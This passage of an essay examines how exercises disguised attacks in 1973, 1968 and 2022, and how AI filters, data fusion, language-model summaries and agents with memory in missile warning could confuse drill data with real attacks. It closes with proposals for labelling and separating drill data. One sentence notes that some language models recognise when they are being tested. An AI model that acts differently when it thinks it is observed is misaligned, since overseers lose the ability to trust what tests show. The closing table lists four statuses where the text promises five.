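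Kara, who had worked on the Commission's staff, later wrote that the exercises did not interfere with NORAD's real mission. He was defending a conclusion he had helped to reach, but he published the clips he relied on. The conclusion is probably right, because other delays were so much longer that an extra thirty seconds would not have saved anyone. Controllers near Boston heard a hijacker's voice at 8:24 and reached the sector 13 minutes later. The sector then could not find the aircraft, and the fighters took off seven minutes after it crashed.

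In missile warning, half a minute would matter more, since the whole decision may have to fit into about eight minutes.

### Egypt's exercise in October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked the Israeli forces that had occupied the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights since the 1967 war. Both armies had massed in plain sight. According to a case study excerpted on Hypothesis, a site where readers annotate documents, the Egyptian press had announced an exercise on the Suez Canal, Tahrir 41, for 1 to 7 October.

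Israel had been through a similar scare in May, when the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, predicted war and the country raised its readiness at considerable cost. The heads of military intelligence disagreed with him, and no attack came. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of essays and documents, being right in May made the intelligence officers more credible in the autumn.

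Historians disagree about whether Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, staged the scare in May. One essay in the CIA's collection says he did, and that he followed it with more troop concentrations to lull the Israelis. Another says negotiations had seemingly averted an Egyptian attack that month. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, describes a strategy of making Israel go on alert periodically until it "became accustomed to these kinds of manoeuvres". Egyptians writing after a success have a reason to present every earlier manoeuvre as part of the plan. But a bluff and a cancelled attack look the same to a defender, who has to pay for an alert in both cases.

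By the first days of October, the forces facing Israel were far larger than in May. On the Golan, aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks well forward, up from 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two, according to the case study on Hypothesis. On the canal, Israeli analysts counted 1,350 Egyptian tanks and 2,000 guns. Israel faced them with 450 soldiers on its front line, 44 guns and 90 tanks nearby, according to The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment*.

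Aryeh Shalev, who headed research in military intelligence, told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise. He put the risk of war at "low" and cited his service's correct assessment in May as a precedent, although the photographs showed that the two build-ups had little in common.

Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, also relied on secret listening devices in Egypt, which they were sure would alert them to any move. The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*, which reports the findings of the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, says the devices were switched off. Egypt had found one some months earlier, and officials limited use of the rest to protect them. Meir and Dayan did not know the devices were off, so they had reason to find the silence reassuring.

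#### Why the CIA agreed

American intelligence had been told about the disguise. In mid-September, a CIA report described Syrian troop movements as war preparations disguised as training, and said that Egypt and Syria had planned a joint operation under the same cover. A report of 29 September described a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along 80 kilometres of front, and said that brigade commanders were already briefing their subordinates.

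On 5 October the CIA wrote that Egypt's activities might be "on a somewhat larger scale and more realistic than previous exercises" but did not look like preparations for an offensive. Charles Allen, one of the analysts responsible, read the sentence aloud at a conference four decades later (WMRA, 2013). "In retrospect, I don't know why we didn't give more warning," he said (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

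Allen offered a partial explanation. When Washington asked the Israelis about the build-up, their firm dismissal of the danger had "a tremendous effect on agency assessments". The CIA's agreement with Israel was poor corroboration because the CIA had partly taken its view from Israel. Analysts in both countries also believed that Sadat would not start a war he expected to lose, and the exercise gave them a harmless explanation for the troops that was consistent with this belief. Without the belief, the exercise would probably not have been a convincing cover, since the American review of the failure called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate".

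Just after midnight on 6 October, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service phoned in a warning from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant. Israel had a few hours to prepare, but most of its army were reservists, and The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on* estimates that even a hurried call-up took days.

### Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Ukraine in 2022

The Soviet Union had used exercises in the same way when it prepared to invade Czechoslovakia, whose Communist government was relaxing censorship and party control. Warsaw Pact forces held repeated manoeuvres in and around the country in the summer of 1968. A large supply exercise in July and August let the Soviet army call up reservists and move fuel forward without announcing a mobilisation. The invasion began on the night of 20 August. Western governments had seen the forces gather but could not tell whether Soviet leaders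 meant to invade or only to frighten the Czechoslovak leaders. The Soviet leaders made their final decision only in mid-August, so even an exact count of tanks in July could not have shown whether they would invade.

In February 2022 the same kind of cover failed to deceive the United States. Russia and Belarus held the exercise Allied Resolve from 10 to 20 February, and both governments had said the Russian troops would then go home. On the last day Belarus announced they would stay. Four days later, Russian columns crossed from Belarus into Ukraine and drove towards Kyiv. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal, which gave the Americans a false alarm similar to Israel's in May 1973.

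American officials had been warning of an invasion since late 2021, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided on one. The officials cited intelligence about Russian war plans and preparations that an exercise did not need, such as stocks of blood for the wounded near the border. These stocks were a better sign than the donor campaign that the KGB's London officers had reported, because blood soon spoils and armies have little reason to move it to the edge of a training area.

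The CIA had a detailed Syrian plan in 1973 and still expected peace, so good intelligence about plans cannot be the whole explanation. In 2022 the Americans also kept to their own judgement when Ukraine's leaders publicly doubted that a full invasion was imminent, much as Israel had doubted an Arab attack. French intelligence doubted it as well. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, later said his analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. They may have been right, but Putin attacked anyway, as Sadat had done.

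### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms can make people less likely to respond to later warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, where false alarms are frequent enough to study.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, some with advice from a computer aid. In one version of the aid, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64 per cent) were false alarms. In another, 38 of 56 (68 per cent) were false. People who received the extra false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The experimenters called the effect significant but moderate, which is about what one would expect when the two rates differ by only four percentage points.

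Field studies of tornadoes have reached different conclusions. Simmons and Sutter's 2009 study of tornado casualties, listed in the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), used American data from 1986 to 2004 to compare places with different shares of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. After a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

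Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents of the south-eastern United States took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates did not correlate with the local record. People who believed that more of the alarms were false were more likely to protect themselves. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, described earlier research on accuracy and response as "incomplete and inconclusive".

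These results do not apply directly to military warning. Residents may ignore the false alarm rate partly because they do not know it. A duty officer or an intelligence chief knows the record and may have suffered consequences for the last alert, so past false alarms could influence him more. Israeli military intelligence remembered the May alert well. However, officers train for their response and work under orders, so they may be less free than residents to ignore a warning. No one has run a comparable experiment on real attack warnings.

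If every earlier build-up was an exercise, concluding that the next one probably is too is reasonable learning rather than complacency. Weather forecasters can safely reason this way because the timing of a tornado doesn't depend on what they expect, but an attacker can wait until the defender has learned to relax.

### How a filter becomes a disguise

The same problem would arise with a rule or a computer program that screens out exercises. Suppose a country has records of 100 foreign build-ups, of which 99 were exercises and one was an attack. A program that labels every build-up an exercise will be right in 99 per cent of cases and miss the attack. If engineers train a better program on the same records, it may learn to treat a press announcement, a familiar season and a familiar name as signs of an exercise. An attacker can easily copy all three. Egypt needed only a newspaper announcement,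 and a forged drill label could serve the same purpose inside a computer network.

Requiring stronger evidence during an exercise has a similar flaw. It reduces false alarms, but it also slows the defender's reaction, which an attacker can exploit if it knows the exercise dates. An attacker sets the dates of its own exercises and may learn the dates of the defender's.

The more reliable signs of an attack are preparations that are hard to fake or that an exercise would not need. An attacker can easily announce an exercise, but would struggle to attack without fuel, ammunition and medical supplies. Some attackers will hide these, and a missile force that is always ready to fire may need few visible preparations.

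A defender can also respond to what the assembled forces could do, even if their government calls the deployment a drill. Israel could have put more troops on the canal each time Egypt massed enough tanks to cross it. That would have been expensive, and Egypt says it wanted to provoke repeated alerts. Between nuclear powers, the policy also carries the risk of escalation that Perroots avoided in November 1983.

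## What does AI change in the warning chain?

NORAD's computers already filtered and combined sensor data in 1979, following rules that programmers had written. With machine learning, engineers instead fit a model to past examples, and this process determines which features count as signs of a missile. It may be impossible to tell afterwards what those features are. Armed forces have disclosed only a few uses of such models in missile warning, and most of those are still planned.

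### What the United States has built and what it wants

US Space Force crews track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). On those figures, five or six events a month are real. To reduce the load, the Space Force paid for a filter that checks dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real events.

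At that rate, crews would see about 240 false tracks for each real one. The perfect score on real events is weaker evidence than it seems. If real events were as rare in the trial as in daily work, only about 83 of the 100,000 tracks were real. A filter that wrongly rejected one real missile in 30 would still have a 6 per cent chance of making no such mistake in the trial. The trial may have included more real events, which would make the result stronger.

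Accounts of the filter differ on what happens to a rejected track. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, that the software would still show a doubtful object to the operator, who would decide. If the software hides a rejected track instead of marking it as doubtful, an officer has no chance to overrule the rejection.

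The filter may not be in use yet. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that operational use would start that year. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* was still discussing how the software could help "if successful". The Space Force did start using new software to process infrared satellite data in 2025, but Space Systems Command, which bought it, did not mention machine learning in the announcement.

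The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that fuses live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of missile threats. This is a request to companies, not a working system. The call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026.

DIU allows the software five seconds to display data after it arrives, but would prefer two. The software would show its results to people and also pass them directly to other machines "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software's alerts should work whether an analyst makes each decision, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated.

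Some of DIU's requirements would help officers recognise drill data. Each output must come with its provenance, its reasoning and a confidence score, and companies must document their training data and how they generated it. But DIU does not ask for a label that separates drill data from real data. It also favours bidders who can generate synthetic data, so the software may handle simulated attacks from the start.

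A headquarters can analyse data with AI without installing it on the consoles that report a launch, so three American accounts of AI in nuclear command that seem to conflict can all be true. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, testified about opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards AI in the nuclear systems, which implies the gap was still open (quoted in Saalman, 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). A year later his successor called AI "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). But in June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

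AI may arrive sooner in systems that try to predict a launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks that the United States is adding AI to systems for finding and disabling missiles before they leave the ground. Such a system would have the same weakness as RYaN, the KGB's programme for predicting an attack. It would have to infer intent from military preparations, and most of those it detected would be for exercises.

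### Russia and China

Russia plans to use AI in its strategic nuclear forces under its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Under Russian doctrine, AI interprets sensor data and advises commanders, who make the decisions, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The programme and doctrine are statements of intent and do not establish that Russian missile warning uses AI today. Russia also has few warning satellites to supply such a system with data. Four may have been working in January 2026, according to *Early warning*, a page on a website that follows Russian nuclear forces.

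China is developing what American officials call an early-warning counterstrike, meaning a launch before the enemy's warheads land. By American estimates, its satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, surveillance and targeting. The requests show what the military wants to buy, which may differ from what it has.

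Chinese military engineers have also published designs that use machine learning to combine measurements of a missile from several sensors, including one design from people linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China probably prefers technical fixes for false alarms to rules that would slow its response. It cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose writers worried more about missing an attack than about false alarms. But one expert, writing in the army's newspaper in 2021, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom acknowledge that the secrecy of China's system makes it hard to be confident about its rules.

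### What have governments promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Its July 2026 list has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report of May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions |
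| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions |
| Russia | Report of 2026 | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement in a "decisive role" |
| China | Statement with the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Statement of February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Decisions to use nuclear weapons; it supports the principle and urges others to adopt it |

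None of these promises limits what warning software may do. The American, British and French wording is broader than the rest because it covers informing a decision, which a warning report does. It requires a person to take part, but that person may see only what the software has already filtered, merged or summarised. The US Congress used narrower wording in its defence act for 2025, which calls for human action in the "execution" of the president's decisions.

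The Arms Control Association found no agreed limits on AI tools in nuclear operations and no active talks between the main nuclear powers about how to apply the principle of human control. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, has pointed out that governments also mean different things by "human control". China's wording has since become vaguer. Saalman notes that China's November 2025 arms control paper went back to requiring human control of "relevant weapons systems", without naming nuclear ones.

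Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system, and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons might be tempted to do the same. But a government can keep the promise and still act on a false alarm. In Hawaii in 2018, a person decided to send the missile alert because he misunderstood a recording.

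### Learning "attack" from a simulator

No country has sensor records of a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers must simulate one to train a model to recognise it. They do have records of smaller attacks. On 1 October 2024, Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, the largest such attack in history according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*. American crews had used lessons from an earlier Iranian attack to build training scenarios and upgrade their software, and an officer said warning times were much better the second time. But these were conventional missiles from one region, so the records contain no example of hundreds of missiles rising from the oceans and from Russian silos towards North America.

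Suppose engineers train a model on real sensor records of ordinary days and simulated records of attacks. If the simulator spaces its launches evenly or omits some real sensor noise, the model can get every training example right by detecting those flaws. It might then give a real attack a low score, but it would give a high score to drill data from the same simulator. If that data leaked into the live warning system, as drill data did in November 1979, officers would see a false attack with a high confidence rating.

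Medical software has failed in this way. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied models built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images of infected patients came from different collections than those of other patients. The models relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the images, and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

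A military example is more encouraging. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained models to identify military vehicles from simulated radar images alone and tested them on real ones. Differences between the simulated and real images made this difficult, but accuracy rose above 95 per cent after the researchers varied the simulated images and combined several models. They could measure the problem because they had real images of the same vehicles. Engineers of early-warning systems have no real mass attack to test against, so they would not know whether a similar correction had worked.

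Northrop Grumman avoids much of this problem by training its filter on real data. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the company would add new foreign weapons to the "training scenarios" as they appeared. A weapon that has flown only a few times would presumably need simulated examples. The real records could also contain drill data, since crews run drills on the live system. If engineers left drill tracks in the logs, the filter could learn to reject a real attack that resembled a drill if the tracks were marked as false, or to let drill data through if they were marked as real.

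### Labels lost in fusion

A fusion program identifies which reports from different sensors concern the same object, then merges them into one track with a single position, speed and confidence score. If one report carries a drill label and another doesn't, the program needs a rule for labelling the merged track. In the tsunami test of February 2018, AccuWeather's computers processed a similar conflict and treated the test as a real warning.

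This kind of fusion went wrong long before machine learning. In March 1980, the new Pave Paws radar matched a simulated target to a real one. The merged report was partly true, which would have made it harder to reject than a report of an entirely imaginary missile.

Richter and Tom also warn that a fused verdict can hide which sensors detected the missile. The American rule of dual phenomenology requires two physically different sources to agree. An officer who sees only "attack, 98 per cent" can't tell whether a satellite and a radar both detected missiles or whether one produced nearly all of the score. Under time pressure, he may accept the number. Richter and Tom base this argument on Chinese technical papers, not on an experiment, and they add that data fusion doesn't prove that China lacks a two-source rule.

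Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite system and a radar system each falsely report an attack on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. Suppose also that drill data gets into the program that combines their data on one day in 10,000 and produces a false attack there. If officers act on that program's output alone, drill data will cause false attack reports 100 times as often as simultaneous errors by the two sensors would. Adding more sensors would not prevent this, because the error enters after them.

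Fusion also has advantages, because it reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working when a sensor fails. DIU's requirement for provenance would preserve much of the information officers need, if they can see it in time. An officer with only a few minutes in total is unlikely to open a file listing the sources of 200 tracks.

### A summary without the word "exercise"

Language models can condense long message traffic, and the Pentagon is interested in using them for this sort of work. In December 2024 it announced trials of generative AI for 15 uses, including command and control, according to Saalman. A summary could leave out a drill label without inventing anything. For example, the first of 40 messages might announce an exercise, and the other 39 might describe missiles, aircraft and orders. A model that condensed the traffic to three sentences might report the missiles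 and the orders but not the exercise, because most of the text was about them. A commander who joined the call late would then read a false report of an attack.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how well models keep a text's qualifications when they summarise it. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific articles. Many of the summaries turned a cautious finding about a particular group into a general claim. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as those by human experts to contain broad generalisations, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

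This experiment supports only part of the argument. The word "exercise" at the head of a message is much more prominent than the limits of a medical trial, and companies have since replaced the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. A model with strict instructions to repeat the label might do so more reliably than a tired officer. But one summary may become the input to another, and every step has to keep the label. If each step kept it 99 times in 100, five steps would lose it about once in 20.

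### Drill content in an agent's memory

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with other software. Many agents save notes and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. Suppose an agent helps a command post through a drill in which the northern radar is supposedly jammed, and saves the note "ignore tracks from the northern radar". A week later, that radar detects real missiles. The agent retrieves the note and rates the detection as unreliable. An agent could also make the opposite error and treat a simulated attack from the drill as evidence that an enemy has already fired.

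*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that when a new task closely resembled one in an agent's memory, the agent tended to produce a similar output. Mistakes in the stored records spread to later tasks, and outdated or irrelevant records made the results worse. Drills are an especially bad case for such an agent because planners try to make them resemble a real attack as closely as possible.

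The experiment used ordinary tasks, and no government has announced that it uses agents with memories in missile warning. But DIU's plan could lead to a slower version of the same error. DIU is asking for automated retraining and software that stores several years of data, and it wants the results of past analysis to feed into training models. If drill data were stored without labels, the next version of the model would learn from it as if it were real.

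### Do people believe the machine?

A wrong result from software does less harm if officers doubt it. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too readily automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to distrust a program even when it performs better than a person.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The crew had to judge a single aircraft in a very short time, much as a warning officer would have to judge a track.

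*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' responses also depended on whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly or lightly tested.

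Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public before most people had much practice with AI, but their results may matter more now. Based on their findings, the riskiest officer would be one who had used AI tools enough to like them but not enough to have seen them fail. A much larger share of any armed force probably fits that description today.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people brief images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers in most cases, so their accuracy fell considerably. When it agreed, they felt more confident. Military warning relies partly on agreement between sources, and these participants treated random agreement as corroboration.

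Training may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. They could consult a language model's advice on six cases. One group received correct advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. The study was small, but the participants, like warning officers, were professionals working in their own field.

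Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against acting on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The US military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and find targets. But one would need to know what the software recommended and how the officers assessed it to call the strike a case of automation bias.

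Warning officers have often been more sceptical than the people in these experiments. In June 1980, they doubted their displays because the sensors and the other command posts contradicted what the displays showed. If software had merged the sensors and displays into one score, the officers would not have had those reasons for doubt. Repeated false alarms from an AI could also make officers distrust it and dismiss a correct warning. Experiments on the public and on doctors can't settle whether officers at a nuclear command post are more likely to trust a false warning or dismiss a correct one.

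### What AI might catch

AI could also prevent some of the mistakes that people have made. Agahi writes that it could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and detect patterns in a sensor's readings that point to a fault. Some Chinese scholars expect similar benefits. Saalman cites one who argued in 2022 that AI would make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgements.

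In November 1979, officers took almost six minutes to dismiss the false attack. A program that met DIU's five-second limit could have flagged, before anyone convened the conference, that the satellite data did not match NORAD's display. In June 1980, it could have compared the displays at the different command posts and immediately flagged that they differed.

Ordinary software could do both of these jobs. The message checks that NORAD's engineers added after the June alarms followed fixed rules. Machine learning is more useful when nobody has foreseen the error, or when the relevant facts are written in prose. A language model that read diplomatic letters could have found Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket and matched the launch site to the track on the Russian radar. Using such a model would also have given an attacker a reason to send a false letter, so officers would still have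 had to check the rocket's path.

These benefits depend on how the program handles its inputs. It has to analyse satellite and radar data separately to find a contradiction between them, because merging the data first may average the contradiction away. Richter and Tom write that separate assessments for each type of sensor would be one sign that China had kept a two-source safeguard, but they see little evidence of this in Chinese military writing. Agahi's examples and DIU's plan would allow either design.

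If a model can learn a simulator's quirks by accident, engineers could train another model to look for them and warn that an apparent attack resembles drill data. Some language models can already recognise when someone is testing them, which suggests that artificial situations often contain such clues. But the detector would create a new way to miss an attack, because it might mistake an unusual real one for a drill. It would also become less reliable as simulators improved, and armed forces want realistic simulators for training both crews and models.

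## How should drill data and real data be kept apart?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country puts drill data into its warning chain 1,000 times a year, and each injection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. Drills will then cause about one false alarm a year. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. If an officer sees an alarm and knows nothing else, the odds that it is real are 1 to 1,000.

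He then looks at a second, independent sensor, which shows an attack 95 per cent of the time when there is one and 1 per cent of the time when there is none. If it shows an attack, he should multiply the odds of a real attack by 95, because that reading is 95 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. If a third independent sensor of the same quality also shows an attack, he should multiply the odds by 95 again.

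| What the officer sees | Odds that the attack is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The same alarm on a second screen fed by the same computer | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| An alarm, and a second sensor that shows nothing | 1 to 19,800 | 0.005% |
| An alarm, and a second sensor that agrees | 95 to 1,000 | 9% |
| An alarm, and two more sensors that agree | 9,025 to 1,000 | 90% |

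Even when all three sources agree, one such alarm in ten is false. That is reliable enough for sending crews to their aircraft but far too unreliable for launching missiles. The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If officers in a crisis had good reason to think an attack 100 times as likely as usual, the probability would reach 90 per cent after the first alarm and only one agreeing sensor. A leak of drill data is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis than in a quiet year.

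Preventing leaks improves the odds in the same way. If engineers cut the chance of a leak from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the odds start at 1 to 10, and a single agreeing sensor raises the probability to 90 per cent. Cutting leaks a hundredfold improves the odds about as much as adding one independent sensor, and it takes no time during an alarm.

### When are two sources independent?

A second screen on the same computer adds no independent check, because it shows every false attack that the first one shows. Usually the overlap is less obvious, as when one fusion program handles the data from all three sensors. If one leak in 100 enters at such a shared point, the probability that an attack is real when all three sensors agree is about 8 per cent instead of 90, because nearly all the false alarms on which they agree come from that point.

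Civil warning officials use the word "corroboration" more loosely. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a message format from the industry standards body OASIS, describes a town where one message sets off television captions, telephones, radios and sirens. People there get "corroboration of the alert through multiple channels" and are more likely to act on it. But if the message is wrong, every channel will repeat the error. Another example in the standard is closer to real corroboration. Each tsunami siren along a beach has its own sensor, and it sounds only when its readings and those of the other sensors together indicate a tsunami.

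Two sources can be independent for one kind of fault but not for another. Under USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a directive on warning of regional missile launches, the first station to detect a launch reports it by voice. The warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain then polls the other stations, which concur, give any details that differ or answer that they have nothing to report. If two stations process the same satellite's signal on separate computers, the poll can expose drill data that has leaked into one computer, but not a false detection by the satellite. The other stations have also heard the first report by the time they answer, which may make them more willing to concur.

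### What is a label worth?

The same arithmetic applies to labels. In the example, there are 1,000 drill messages a year and one real attack report every 1,000 years, a ratio of a million to one. Suppose one in 1,000 real reports is mislabeled as a drill. A message labeled as a drill then has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and an officer can safely ignore it.

A drill label is strong evidence that a message is not a real attack only as long as outsiders cannot forge it. If half of all attacks began with a forged drill label, the odds that a labelled message was a real attack would still be only about 1 to 2 million, because real drills are so common. A program that discarded every labelled message would therefore almost never be wrong about a single message, but it would miss half of all attacks.

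A missing label is just as likely in a dangerous leak as in an attack, because dangerous leaks are drill messages that have lost their labels. Among all messages, a missing label does make an attack more likely, since drill messages lose their labels once in 1,000 times and real reports hardly ever carry one. It changes the odds against an attack from a million to one to 1,000 to one, which is where the example began. Those starting odds already account for the missing label, so an officer who adjusts them by another factor of 1,000 counts the same fact twice and wrongly ends with even odds.

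Real messages therefore need a label too. If the live system marks its reports as real in a way that drill equipment cannot copy, an officer who receives a message with neither label knows that something has gone wrong with it.

### Six safeguards, from strongest to weakest

Drill data can't reach a live display if no path connects them, so the strongest safeguard is to run drills and tests on separate machines. NORAD did this for software tests after November 1979. But separate machines don't block false data from the equipment that feeds the warning system. In March 1980 the false data came from a radar and a satellite ground station, and no government is likely to build a second radar for tests. Some machines also change roles, like the mobile ground station in Colorado that served both for training and as a reserve. Simulated missile data has to be cleared from such a station before it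 switches from a drill to real duty.

GAO describes NORAD's communications computers as a pair, with one handling live data while the other ran as a backup. The backup would have been convenient for drills because it was already there, but using it that way would have left the live computer without a backup. It would also have put simulated attacks on a machine designed to take over the live lines immediately.

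Designers often want some connection between the live and drill systems, because a realistic drill needs current facts such as which satellites are working. A one-way link can carry these to the drill system. The simplest is an optical fibre with a light source at the live end, a detector at the drill end and nothing that could send light back. No setting can make a detector transmit, whereas a firewall blocks traffic by software rules and can fail if somebody writes a bad one. The live system can't receive confirmation that its data arrived, so it has to send everything more than once or add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair errors. It also can't receive simulated attacks to show on its consoles, so crews need a second set of consoles for these drills.

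Where drill and live traffic must share a line, separate cryptographic keys can keep them apart. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code that is attached to each message, and the receiver uses a secret key to check it. The redundancy check that NORAD added after June 1980 was similar but needed no secret key, so it could catch accidental errors but would not have stopped a forger. If drill machines hold only drill keys, a live receiver will fail to verify anything they send, even if a technician plugs in the wrong cable. The code should cover both the label and the contents of a message, so that nobody can change either one separately.

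Keys have weaknesses of their own:

- The key should belong to the machine that generates the simulated data. If an operator selects it with a switch, he can select the wrong one, as the operator in Australia did with his test switch.
- Planners like to replay recordings of real launches in drills. Those recordings carry codes that the live system once accepted, so engineers must remove the old codes, sign the data again with a drill key and make live receivers reject messages with old time stamps.
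- A key can expire or fail to load, and then a genuine warning will not verify. A receiver that discarded it would turn a clerical error into a missed attack. It should show the message and say that it could not verify it.

The more the format of a drill message differs from that of a real one, the more errors it takes to turn one into the other by accident. If a line corrupts one binary digit in a million at random, and a drill code differs from a real code by one digit, a drill message has a 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a real one. If the codes differ by four digits, the chance is 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. The second figure is too optimistic because failed components do not err at random, but more differences still make an accidental change less likely. A format that live programs cannot read is safer still, but a drill that uses it does not exercise those programs, so designers usually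 settle for a label inside a common format.

A label works only if every program and person that handles the data reads it, passes it on and acts on it. Screen markings, such as a coloured border or a watermark, are the least reliable safeguard because people stop noticing what they see every day. If the border is set by a console switch rather than by the label on the data, it could also read "drill" while the crew is watching a real attack.

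Several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one. If three layers each fail one time in 100, and for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if one technician sets up the network, loads the keys and chooses the template, a single misunderstanding can defeat all three.

### The Common Alerting Protocol

The Common Alerting Protocol shows what a good machine-readable label looks like. It is a format for emergency alerts of all kinds, and the US Department of Defense was among the organisations behind the 2010 version, according to the announcement by OASIS (2010). The United Nations' telecommunications agency has also issued it, as ITU's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014). Every message must have a status field with one of five values:

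| Status | What recipients should do |
|---|---|
| Actual | All the people it is addressed to may act on it |
| Exercise | Only designated participants act on it; a note should identify the exercise |
| System | Nothing; the message supports the alert network's own functions |
| Test | Disregard it; it is for technical testing only |
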